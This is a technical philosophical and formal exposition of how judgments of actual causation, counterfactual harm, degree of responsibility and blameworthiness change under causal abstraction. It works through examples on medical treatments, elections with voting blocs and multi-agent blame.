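Halpern and Pass define causation for any model that contains counterfactuals, whether or not it has equations. On their definition, A is a cause of B if both happened and there is a fact C, from a list of permitted facts, such that B would not have happened if A had not happened and C had still been true. A must also satisfy a minimality condition, as in AC3. The definition also applies to David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, in which we ask what happens in the possible worlds closest to ours.

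Suppose two reasoners have models with different variables but use the same list of facts to hold fixed, and both can express every fact on it. If their models agree about all the counterfactuals that involve those facts, they will agree about which of the events they can both describe were causes. But for the broken bottle, the list has to include the fact that Billy's rock missed, which somebody who only counts hits can't express. The choice of list therefore raises the same problem as the choice of variables. Still, a list lets two people who disagree about the cause see which fact only one of them is holding fixed.

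The definition becomes useless if the list is long enough to include every statement of the form "A happened or B didn't", because any event that happened is then a cause of any outcome that happened. Suppose A and B both happened. The statement is true because A happened. If A had not happened and the statement had still been true, B could not have happened.

The verdict also depends on which worlds are closest. Halpern and Pass describe Bob, who runs away from a bomb he could have defused by entering a 100-digit code. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion, because some code would have prevented it. Under the new definition, with a list that contains no "or" statements, whether running away is a cause depends on what he would have entered if he had stayed. If he didn't know the code, it probably isn't a cause. Halpern and Pass find this more reasonable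 for a 100-digit code than for a one-digit code, which he could have guessed.

If Suzy doesn't throw either in the closest world where Billy doesn't throw, then Billy's throw is even a but-for cause of the broken bottle. Structural causal models prevent this by holding the context fixed. Otherwise we need a standard for which worlds are closest, and McDonald (2022) argues in *Actual Causation* that closeness between worlds is as hard to pin down as the aptness of a model.

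## When does a judgment of harm survive abstraction?

Judging whether an action harmed somebody requires a causal model, a measure of the person's welfare, and a baseline to compare that welfare with. Many philosophers accept the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. In 2022, two groups of researchers formalized this idea. They disagree about the baseline and about what kind of causation harm involves, and an abstraction must meet different conditions to preserve the judgments each definition gives.

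### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the action somebody took with a default action in the same context. Write a for the action, ā for the default and U for the person's welfare. In context u, the harm is

h(u) = max(0, U under ā − U under a)

The benefit is the same expression with the two terms swapped. If we know what happened but not the context, we average h over the contexts consistent with what happened. To predict the harm of an action, we average over all contexts. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected welfare between the action and the default. Two actions can therefore have the same expected welfare but different expected harm, as long as their expected benefits differ by the same amount.

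In the main example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Richens and colleagues model this with three independent traits: half of patients would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Everybody recovers with treatment 1 except resistant patients who would have died untreated, and everybody recovers with treatment 2 except allergic patients.

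| Patients | Share | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recover untreated, not allergic | 0.40 | lives | lives | lives |
| recover untreated, allergic | 0.10 | lives | lives | dies |
| die untreated, not resistant, not allergic | 0.24 | dies | lives | lives |
| die untreated, not resistant, allergic | 0.06 | dies | lives | dies |
| die untreated, resistant, not allergic | 0.16 | dies | dies | lives |
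| die untreated, resistant, allergic | 0.04 | dies | dies | dies |

With either treatment, 80% of patients live. Let welfare be 1 for survival and 0 for death, and let the default be no treatment. Treatment 1 then harms nobody and benefits 30% of patients. Treatment 2 harms the 10% in the second row and benefits 40%. Richens and colleagues note that doctors favour treatment 1 and attribute this to the difference in harm.

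To build the preference into a decision rule, they subtract λ times the expected harm from expected welfare, where λ measures the decision-maker's aversion to harm. Any λ above 0 favours treatment 1. If only treatment 2 is available, it scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, compared with 0.5 for no treatment, so the rule still favours it when λ is below 3.

### What recovery rates leave out

Interventional consistency compares only the three recovery rates, which are 50%, 80% and 80%. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, these rates are compatible with either treatment harming anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. For example, treatment 2 would harm nobody if everybody with the allergy would have died untreated, and 20% of patients if they would all have recovered. A model of either kind is an exact transformation of the one in the table, so we can't determine which treatment is more harmful from an abstraction that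 guarantees only interventional consistency.

Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, propose maximising average welfare while keeping the worst-case expected harm below a limit. This rule is sensible when we know only trial results. But the worst-case expected harm here is 20% for both treatments, so the rule doesn't give us a reason to prefer treatment 1 either.

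We also cannot assume that the outcomes with and without treatment are independent. Under Beckers's independence rule, the share of patients harmed would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for both treatments, which is right for treatment 2 but wrong for treatment 1. Watson and Beckers (2026) prove in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that if there may be hidden traits, and we assume nothing else about them, the bounds are the same as in deterministic models.

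One could also keep the recovery rates and give deaths under treatment 2 a worse score. But Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any score based only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome can fail. Some change in how actions lead to outcomes would give the best expected score to a needlessly harmful action, meaning one for which an alternative has less expected harm and at least as much expected welfare. A fixed penalty for deaths under treatment 2, for instance, would remain even if the allergy came to affect only patients who would have died anyway.

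### Harm as an actual cause of low welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare, d, instead of a default action. On their definition, an action x harms somebody if it meets two conditions:

- **H1.** The person's welfare in the actual outcome, o, is below d.
- **H2.** There are an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′ such that doing x rather than x′ was an actual cause of o rather than o′.

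"Actual cause" here follows the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. *Strict* harm also requires condition H3, which says that, with nothing held fixed, x′ would not have left the person worse off than x did.

In *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), the same researchers define the amount of harm, with u for welfare, as the largest value of

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

over all the alternatives x′ and outcomes o′ that meet the causal part of H2. The default limits how much harm somebody can do by failing to be generous. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, a tip of t dollars gives the waiter welfare t/100, and a $20 tip is customary. If Alice has only $5 and leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30 and leaves $1, the harm is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, because the waiter could not expect more than $20.

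If recovery is taken as the default level, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. The figure for treatment 1 is 16% because, of the 20% who die with it, four in five would have lived with treatment 2. Everyone who dies with treatment 2 counts as harmed, including those who would have died of the disease, because the treatment killed them first.

### Preemption, rescue and golf clubs

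*A Causal Analysis of Harm* includes a story in which Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so the heart attack did him no harm under a simple counterfactual comparison. On the actual-cause account, the heart attack did harm him, because we can hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him.

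Richens and colleagues handle such cases with path-specific harm, which counts an action's effects along some causal paths but not others. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have, we can hold fixed that Eve didn't steal them and conclude that Alice harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that there is no rule for choosing the paths, so a modeller can tailor the result.

According to Richens and colleagues, we need this freedom because people ask different questions about harm. In one story, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents a second thief from taking $2. In another, somebody shoots Bob painlessly before a captor can torture him to death. Both stories have the same equations, but only the first thief seems to have harmed Bob. Richens and colleagues therefore exclude the effect on the second thief's behaviour but include the effect on the captor's. If the default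 is that nobody attacks Bob, the actual-cause account classifies both stories as harm but not strict harm.

Holding facts fixed can also produce a judgment of harm where there seems to be none. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, a soldier is drowning and his officer doesn't try to save him. An enemy sniper shoots the soldier because there is no rescue attempt, and a second sniper would have shot him if there had been one. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed that the second sniper didn't shoot, a rescue attempt would have saved him, so on the actual-cause account the officer harmed the soldier.

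Both accounts need a baseline to separate harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs but keeps them, Robin would have been better off with the gift, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Richens and colleagues would make keeping the clubs the default action, while Beckers and colleagues set the default welfare at Robin's level without the clubs. The default can depend on custom, so Beckers and colleagues think a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States but not in much of Europe.

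A single default level can fail when two people affect the same outcome. Suppose Eve robs Bob, but would not have dared if Alice had given Bob a golf club. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default must be above Bob's welfare after the robbery. But then Alice's keeping her clubs also counts as harm. If each person instead has their own default action, we can say that Eve harmed Bob and Alice failed to benefit him.

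Default actions have problems too. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that here we should compare the drug with no treatment. Beckers and colleagues find this baseline unacceptable as a general standard for medicine, since a doctor who never treated anybody would never harm anybody. Richens and colleagues also object to the figure of 16% for treatment 1, arguing that doctors usually compare a medicine with a placebo, not with whichever treatment would have been best for each patient.

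### What the default-action account needs

Suppose we want a coarse model to give the right amount of harm on Richens and colleagues' definition. Three conditions are enough:

1. The coarse model is counterfactually consistent with the detailed one. For verdicts about individual cases, this means having a context map.
2. Welfare depends only on the coarse state, so that U_L(v) = U_H(τ(v)) for every detailed state v.
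3. Both the action and the default are permitted interventions, and each has one coarse counterpart.

In any context u, welfare under the default is then the same in both models:

U_L(M_L(u, ā)) = U_H(τ(M_L(u, ā))) = U_H(M_H(τ_U(u), ω(ā)))

The first step uses condition 2, and the second uses the context map. The same argument works for the action a, so the difference between the two welfare levels carries over, and so does the harm. To get the right expected harm, the coarse model also needs the probabilities that the context map induces.

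The third condition is easy to violate. Suppose a hospital records only whether a patient received treatment 2. The coarse action "not treatment 2" then covers both no treatment and treatment 1. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients compared with no treatment, and 16% compared with treatment 1 (the second and fourth rows of the table). If the hospital gives treatment 1 to a random half of its other patients, we could average the two figures and get 13%, but 13% is not the harm relative to either alternative.

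It also matters that the default stays the same throughout a comparison. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an example with three options for latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Results, from worse to better |
|---|---|
| no treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
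| weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 recover without side effects |

From best to worst, the outcomes rank as latent tuberculosis, multidrug resistance, extensive resistance and death. At least half of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

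Sawant and Stensrud regard this as a reason to reject counterfactual harm. But the cycle depends on changing the baseline after each switch. If the default is always no treatment, strong antibiotics harm between a third and a half of patients, and weak antibiotics harm between two thirds and five sixths. With one fixed default, each option has a single expected harm, so the ranking can't be circular. An abstraction that changed the default between comparisons could bring the cycle back.

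### Harm without individual counterfactuals

An abstraction has to preserve less if we define harm differently. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, describe *interventionist harm*, which occurs when a patient gets a treatment that lowers expected welfare for people with the same relevant features. They argue that this definition fits medical practice, where a doctor can meet the standard of care even if some patients would have done better with another treatment. Neither of Richens and colleagues' treatments is harmful by this definition, since both raise the survival rate.

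Interventionist harm survives abstraction under interventional consistency if welfare depends on the coarse state and the coarse model keeps the relevant features. An example by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl shows why those features matter. A drug lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It harms no women, but among men it saves 49% and kills 21%. They infer these effects by combining trial data with records of patients' own treatment choices.

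Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that we can find the harm without individual counterfactuals if we include the treatment each man intended to take. The drug lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among the men who intended to take it and raises it by 70 among those who didn't. A coarse model that leaves out the men's intentions shows only the average benefit.

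They prove that, with this variable included, the two approaches detect harm in exactly the same cases. But the result covers only whether the data prove that there is some harm, not how much there is. A trial of Richens and colleagues' treatments would not prove harm under either approach, so the result cannot be used to tell the two treatments apart.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's game of Russian roulette raises a different objection to counterfactual harm. Suppose the default is a six-chamber gun, and the two spins are independent. Switching to a seven-chamber gun saves the player with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and harms the player with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Under Richens and colleagues' rule, anyone whose λ is above 0.2 should keep the more dangerous gun. One solution in *Russian roulette* (2024) is to assign welfare to each player's chance of survival instead of the result of each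 spin, which makes the safer gun better for everybody.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends giving extra weight to harm by applying the same numbers to a bail decision. Suppose 6/7 of arrested people would avoid another arrest if they had to pay cash bail, and 5/6 would if the judge released them without bail. Choosing release no longer seems absurd here. So an aversion to counterfactual harm may suit only some decisions, and we can't tell which ones from a coarse model that contains only these two probabilities.

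### Two attackers and one victim

Beckers and colleagues define harm in terms of actual causes, so counterfactual consistency does not guarantee that a judgment of harm survives abstraction. We can turn the story of Suzy and Billy into a shooting. Dan and Eva both fire at Victor. Dan's bullet kills him. Eva's hits him a moment later and would have killed him if he had still been alive. The detailed model has a variable for each person's fatal hit, and the coarse model replaces these variables with one for the number of fatal hits. Victor's welfare is 1 if he lives and 0 if he dies, and its default level is 1.

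In the detailed model, we can hold fixed that Eva's bullet didn't kill Victor, so Dan's shot harmed him by 1 and Eva's didn't harm him. In the coarse model, neither shot is a cause by itself, so neither harmed him, although the two shots together did. Yet this coarse model is a constructive abstraction and preserves every coarse counterfactual.

Under the simple default-action definition, with not shooting as the default, neither Dan nor Eva harmed Victor in either model. This verdict survives abstraction, but it is also what led people to look for other definitions. Path-specific harm would give the expected answer in the detailed model but not in the coarse one, where the count of fatal hits does not represent the relevant path separately.

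The two treatments show how sensitive the amounts can be. A model might at first have variables only for treatment and survival. We can then add one for whether the disease killed the patient and another for whether the patient had a fatal reaction to treatment 2. These additions don't change any counterfactual about treatment and survival.

| Variables in the model | Treatment 1, actual-cause account | Treatment 2, actual-cause account | Treatments 1 and 2, default-action account |
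|---|---|---|---|
| treatment and survival | 16% | 16% | 0% and 10% |
| also whether the disease killed the patient | 16% | 20% | 0% and 10% |
| also whether the patient had a fatal reaction | 20% | 20% | 0% and 10% |

The differences come from the 4% of patients who would die under either treatment. If such a patient dies from treatment 2, we need the second model in order to hold fixed that the disease didn't kill her. If she dies with treatment 1, the third model lets us hold fixed that she had no fatal reaction. She would then have lived with treatment 2, because it works for everybody who doesn't react to it. Beckers and colleagues' figures of 16% and 20% match the second model, and adding one more variable to it removes the difference between the treatments that they set out to explain.

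These percentages never fall as we add variables, which follows from the one-way result about actual causes. Suppose the action has its own variable in both models, welfare depends only on the coarse state, and the default level is the same. If the action harms somebody in the coarse model, it harms that person at least as much in the detailed model, so the coarse model's figure is a lower bound. The two figures are equal if, whenever there is harm in the detailed model, some witness made of whole cells gives the same amount.

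The coarse model must also keep the alternatives that make the action harmful. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car hits a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and its passenger, Bob, suffers a minor injury. Doing nothing would have injured Bob more seriously, so if that was the car's only other option, hitting the fence was not strictly harmful. But Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered to safety. If he is right, hitting the fence is strictly harmful in a model that includes this third option. Merging "alert Bob" with "do nothing" would hide that harm.

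### When the victims trade places

Harm can vanish even if the causal side of an abstraction is perfect. Suppose a policy kills Ann, and without it Bob would have died instead. Let A be 1 if the government adopts the policy, and let D₁ and D₂ be 1 if Ann and Bob die. The detailed equations are:

D₁ = A
D₂ = 1 − A

The coarse model keeps A and replaces D₁ and D₂ with the number of deaths, N = D₁ + D₂. Its equation is N = 1, since one person dies either way. The model is a constructive abstraction, with D₁ and D₂ grouped in one cell, and it gives the right number of deaths under every permitted intervention in every context.

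| | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare | Total welfare | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the policy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the policy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the default is to have no policy, the policy harms Ann by 1 and benefits Bob by 1. It also harms Ann on the actual-cause account if her default is to stay alive, because she would have lived without the policy. In the coarse model the policy changes nothing, so it can't have harmed anyone. The abstraction violates the second of the three conditions, because the number of deaths doesn't determine Ann's welfare.

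We need to calculate each person's harm before adding, because adding welfare first lets Bob's gain cancel Ann's loss. Total welfare, 2 − N, depends only on the number of deaths, N, but harm to total welfare can be less than the sum of the individual harms. It is never more, because max(0, x + y) is at most max(0, x) + max(0, y).

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* contains a similar case, in which somebody must choose which of two children lives. The chooser would be equally unhappy with either choice, so simply comparing the two choices shows no harm to the chooser. Beckers and colleagues do find harm, because they hold fixed that the first child lives and then switch the choice, which leaves both children alive. This requires a separate variable for each child's survival. Elsewhere, they recommend combining everything that makes up an outcome into one variable and not intervening on its parts.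 If they did that here, they would no longer find harm.

A count of deaths can also make a harmful act look purely beneficial. *Quantifying Harm* discusses a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Deaths would fall from five to one, so a model that only counts deaths shows a benefit of four lives and no harm. Beckers and colleagues calculate harm separately for each person, with that person's current health as the default. They conclude that taking the organs harms Billy, while leaving him alone harms nobody. This works only if the patients' default includes their dying. If their default were survival, leaving Billy alone would meet H1 and H2 for all five.

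To repair the coarse model, we have to track each person's welfare separately. Counting deaths by town would reveal the harm only if Ann and Bob lived in different towns. Adding a variable for the number of people harmed wouldn't work, because the map τ translates one state at a time and harm depends on a comparison between two states.

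## Do degrees of responsibility and blame survive abstraction?

Replacing Ann and Bob with a count of deaths hides the harm to Ann. Similarly, merging the people who bring about an outcome changes how responsible each of them is, even in a coarse model that preserves every counterfactual.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1. An event that isn't a cause of the outcome has degree 0. A cause has degree

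1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values we must change to make the event decisive. If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 6 votes to 5, each of his six voters is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If he wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before one vote decides the result, so each voter has degree 1/6.

This definition builds on an early version of the Halpern–Pearl account, which allows other variables to take values they didn't actually have. Under the modified definition, no single voter is a cause of an 11–0 win, but any six are jointly a cause. Dividing one by the size of the smallest joint cause that includes a given voter again gives 1/6. Halpern reaches a similar verdict on causation for two companies that pollute a river.

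Only causes have a positive degree of responsibility, so any abstraction that changes which events are causes also changes the degrees. In the detailed model of the broken bottle, Suzy's throw has degree 1 and Billy's has degree 0. In the model that counts hits, each throw has degree 1/2.

### Ninety-nine voters or three blocs

The degree can also change when the causes are undisputed. In Beckers and Halpern's election, 99 voters form three blocs of 33. Suppose a proposal needs 50 votes and everybody votes for it.

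A voter could have defeated the proposal by switching if 49 others had voted no, because the proposal would then have had exactly 50 votes. With fewer changes, one vote would not have mattered, so k is 49 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/50.

Now let the variables be the blocs' totals. No bloc is decisive on its own, because the other two gave 66 votes without it. But if one of those two had given only 16, their total would have been 49, and the remaining bloc would have been decisive. That takes one change, so each bloc's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

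We can repeat the calculation for blocs of other sizes. In each case, everybody outside the bloc must give at most 49 votes.

| Size of each bloc | Votes from everybody else | Votes they must lose | Blocs that must change (k) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 49 | 49 | 1/50 |
| 3 | 96 | 47 | 16 | 1/17 |
| 11 | 88 | 39 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 33 | 66 | 17 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

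Each of these models is a constructive abstraction of the one with individual voters, and they all describe the same election. The degree of responsibility differs between models because it depends on how many variables we have to change. Cutting a bloc's total from 33 to 16 takes one change in the coarse model, but in the model with individual voters, 17 people have to vote differently.

In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) prove a link between a group's actions being an actual cause of an outcome and the group having had a strategy to prevent it, with everyone else acting as the causal model prescribes. The smallest group that could have defeated the proposal consists of 50 voters in one model and two blocs in the other.

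Degrees of responsibility also depend on which values a coarse variable can take. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern describes two people who control 8 and 3 votes and cast them all for Mr. B. If they can't split their votes, the first has degree 1 and the second has degree 0. If they can, the second has degree 1/2, because she would be decisive if the first split 4–4. Her degree would still be 1/2 if she had one vote and the other person had 1,000. Halpern calls the definition "admittedly naive" and suggests alternatives, such as counting how many of the first person's possible splits would make the second decisive. Three of the eight would, which gives her 3/8.

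Chockler and Halpern suggest giving variables weights. A variable's degree is then its weight divided by the sum of its weight and the weights of the variables that must change. This doesn't help with the blocs, since 33/(33 + 33) is still 1/2. Weighting the changes by the number of votes involved works better. A bloc then has degree 33/(33 + 17) = 33/50, and a voter has 1/(1 + 49) = 1/50, so the bloc's degree is the sum of its members' degrees. To use this measure in general, we would need to know how many detailed changes each coarse change requires. Adding the members' degrees also fails for a bloc that can defeat the proposal by itself, because the bloc's degree can't exceed 1.

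With the original measure, we can't recover the members' degrees of responsibility by dividing their bloc's degree among them. Splitting 1/2 equally gives each member 1/66 instead of 1/50. The degrees add up to 1.98 for the voters and 1.5 for the blocs, so they aren't shares of a fixed total. If a bloc had given only 20 votes, the coarse model wouldn't record which members voted yes, so an equal split would also assign responsibility to members who voted no.

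### Degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations the agent considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and they know that one rifle has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1, and the others have 0. But if each rifle is equally likely to be loaded, each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

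Degree of blame is an average of degrees of responsibility, so it also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely when she throws her rock: the bottle is already broken, both rocks will hit at once, hers will hit first, or Billy won't throw. In a model with a variable for each hit, her degrees of responsibility are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is 5/8. Without these variables, her degree of responsibility in the third situation falls to 1/2, which lowers her degree of blame to 1/2.

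Interventional consistency isn't enough to preserve degree of blame, even though blame depends on what the agent believed beforehand. In the two-coin example, a doctor who gives the treatment has degree of blame 0 for the patient's death in model A, where the treatment never affects anybody, and 1/2 in model B, where it kills half of patients.

### Blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. They start with how much more probable an act a makes the outcome than an alternative a′ would:

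δ = max(0, P(outcome under a) − P(outcome under a′))

They then reduce δ if the alternative would have cost the agent more. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but few people would blame Bob for Tom's death. With c for cost and N for a number larger than any of the costs, they multiply δ by

(N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N

A larger N gives cost less importance. The act's degree of blameworthiness is the highest result for any alternative.

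Each probability in δ involves a single intervention. So δ is the same in a coarse model as in the detailed model if the coarse model is interventionally consistent and includes the outcome and all the agent's options. In the two-coin example, δ is 0 in both models, but if a treated patient dies, the treatment's degree of responsibility is 0 in model A and 1 in model B.

In the full definition, we calculate an act's cost by setting variables such as effort and danger to the values they would have had under that act, while leaving the rest of the case unchanged. This combines two interventions in the same context, so interventional consistency doesn't always determine the result. Interventional consistency is enough if each act has a fixed cost, or if these variables contribute a separate term to utility and affect nothing else that matters.

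An example that Chockler and Halpern take from Glenn Shafer shows how judging an act in advance differs from judging a particular case. Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300. Before anybody falls ill, δ is 0.1 and the expected damage is $30. Interventional consistency preserves both figures.

Suppose Glenn then catches a cold. Chockler and Halpern assume that spraying never prevents a cold, so of every 30 people who catch one after spraying, 10 would otherwise have stayed well. Joe's degree of blame is therefore 1/3, and the damage is $100. Without that assumption, Tian and Pearl's bounds put the probability that the spraying made the difference between 1/3 and 1, so the damage could be anything from $100 to $300.

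Blameworthiness can also survive the loss of a variable that we need to judge causation. In a story by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith. If he hadn't, Black would have tried to persuade him to shoot Smith. Suppose Black had a 90% chance of succeeding. Ignoring costs, Jones's blameworthiness is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, whether or not the model has a variable for Black's persuasion. But if Black would in fact have succeeded, we need that variable to show that the poisoning was an actual cause of Smith's death.

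If Black were certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness would be 0, even though Jones meant to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result and treat intention as a separate part of moral responsibility. Their definition of intention is more sensitive to the choice of variables. Suppose somebody pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five other people. Two models can both be right about what happens when the lever is pulled but differ on what the person intended. Under the definition, the person intended the collision but not the man's death if the model has a separate variable for each, and intended the death if a single variable covers both.

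### One agent or many?

Merging agents can change blameworthiness because a group has options that its members don't have individually. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, and they all do. Each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0, since his own choice would almost certainly have made no difference. If we treat the fishermen as a single agent, its blameworthiness could be close to 1, because together they could have saved the fish. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore account for how hard it is for the group to coordinate, so if no two fishermen speak the same language, the group also has little blameworthiness.

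Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a stricter test: an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. Suppose a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support him, and both refuse. Neither could have ensured his survival alone, so nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call a responsibility gap. The opposite problem is diffusion. Suppose fish die only if two factories both pollute a river, and both do. Each factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible and can blame each other. If a model merges the board and the governor into "the state", or the factories into "industry", it has a single responsible agent, so neither problem appears.

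Friedenberg and Halpern divide a group's blameworthiness among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. We add the members to the group one at a time and record how much each one raises the group's blameworthiness. A member's share is the average of this increase over every possible order. The shares add up to the group's blameworthiness.

To apply this to the election, we assume that coordination is free and that passing the proposal was wrong. A group then has blameworthiness 1 if it could have defeated the proposal and 0 if it couldn't.

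| | Degree of responsibility | Blameworthiness, if everybody else is sure to vote yes | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter | 1/50 | 0 | 1/99 |
| One bloc of 33 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| All 99 voters as one agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here a bloc's Shapley share is the sum of its members' shares, but only because the blocs are equal. In the 11–0 election, each voter's share is 1/11. If we merge eight of the voters into a bloc and leave the other three as they are, the bloc could have changed the result on its own, so its share is 1 instead of 8/11. Each of the other three then has a share of 0 instead of 1/11.

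The table also shows that a bloc's blameworthiness can differ from the sum of its members' shares. Friedenberg and Halpern accept this, and require the shares to add up only for the group of all agents. They note that the philosopher David Cooper would probably reject even that requirement. He compared some collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which we can't divide among the ingredients.

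A group's total blameworthiness may not determine its members' shares. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a seven-person committee votes down a bill that everybody thinks should pass. They calculate blameworthiness using one member's beliefs about the others and the cost of changing her own vote. Her share is about 0.073 if that cost is 2,000 and about 0.120 if it is 500, but the committee's blameworthiness is about 0.390 in both cases.

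*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to systems that involve chance. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. If they brake, the first fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, and they crash.

| What the cars do | Probability of a crash |
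|---|---|
| neither brakes | 1 |
| only the second brakes | 0.6 |
| only the first brakes | 0.2 |
| both brake | 0.12 |

The cars share responsibility for the avoidable part of the risk, 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The first car's share is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64. The second car's share is the remaining 0.24. Each probability in the table involves a single joint action, so an interventionally consistent model that keeps the cars separate preserves both shares. If we merge the cars into one agent, its responsibility is 0.88, but we can't recover the shares from that number.

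### When the judge's model is finer than the agent's

Suppose a drug kills 60% of patients with a heart condition and 10% of other patients. Without the drug, 20% of each group die. One patient in ten has the condition, but a doctor's model doesn't include the condition. The doctor expects the drug to reduce the death rate from 20% to 15%, so prescribing it has blameworthiness 0.

A judge then uses a model that includes the condition to review the death of a patient who had it. If the judge assumes, like the doctor, that the patient had a one in ten chance of having the condition, the death rates are still 15% and 20%, and the blameworthiness is still 0. If the judge assumes that the doctor knew about the condition, the rates are 60% and 20%, and the blameworthiness is 0.4. The blameworthiness changes because of the extra information about the patient, not because the judge's equations are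 more detailed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the judge to use the beliefs the agent should have had. They give the example of a doctor who was too lazy to read a warning about patients with heart conditions. Their definition doesn't settle how much the doctor should have found out, so the judge has to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on the coarse model.

A finer model can also include options that the agent overlooked. Suppose model B of the two-coin example is correct, and a blood test would let the doctor save every patient by treating only those with the trait. Treating patients without testing them then has blameworthiness 1/2 (ignoring the cost of the test), but it has blameworthiness 0 in a model where the only options are to treat or not to treat.

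The judge also knows how the case turned out. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories use what the agent believed, should have believed, or believes after the event. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness uses only beliefs from before the act. They cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, but also consider what the act caused when deciding on punishment. An interventionally consistent model may therefore be enough to judge how wrong an act was, but not how severely to punish it.

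## Can agreement about counterfactuals be tested or learned?

To decide whether a drug killed a particular patient, a judge needs a model that is right about what would have happened without the drug. A clinical trial, however large, usually can't confirm that the model is right about this, because it never shows both outcomes for the same patient. To learn more, we have to add assumptions about what affects what, or study a system that lets us run the same case twice.

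### Causal diagrams over clusters

A causal diagram can supply the extra assumptions, but drawing one for a detailed model is often infeasible. An image of 128 by 128 pixels has more than 16,000 variables, and nobody can say which pixels affect which. Xia and Bareinboim use a cluster causal diagram, which treats each cell as a single node. An arrow runs from one cell to another if at least one variable in the first directly affects a variable in the second. A dashed two-headed arrow joins two cells if a hidden influence affects both.

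A question about the coarse variables is *identifiable* if the diagram and the data determine its answer. This means that whenever a detailed model and a coarse model both fit the diagram and match on the available data, they also give the same answer to the question. Xia and Bareinboim prove that this is equivalent to ordinary identifiability in the coarse model. Researchers can therefore translate their data into coarse terms and use existing methods without knowing the detailed equations.

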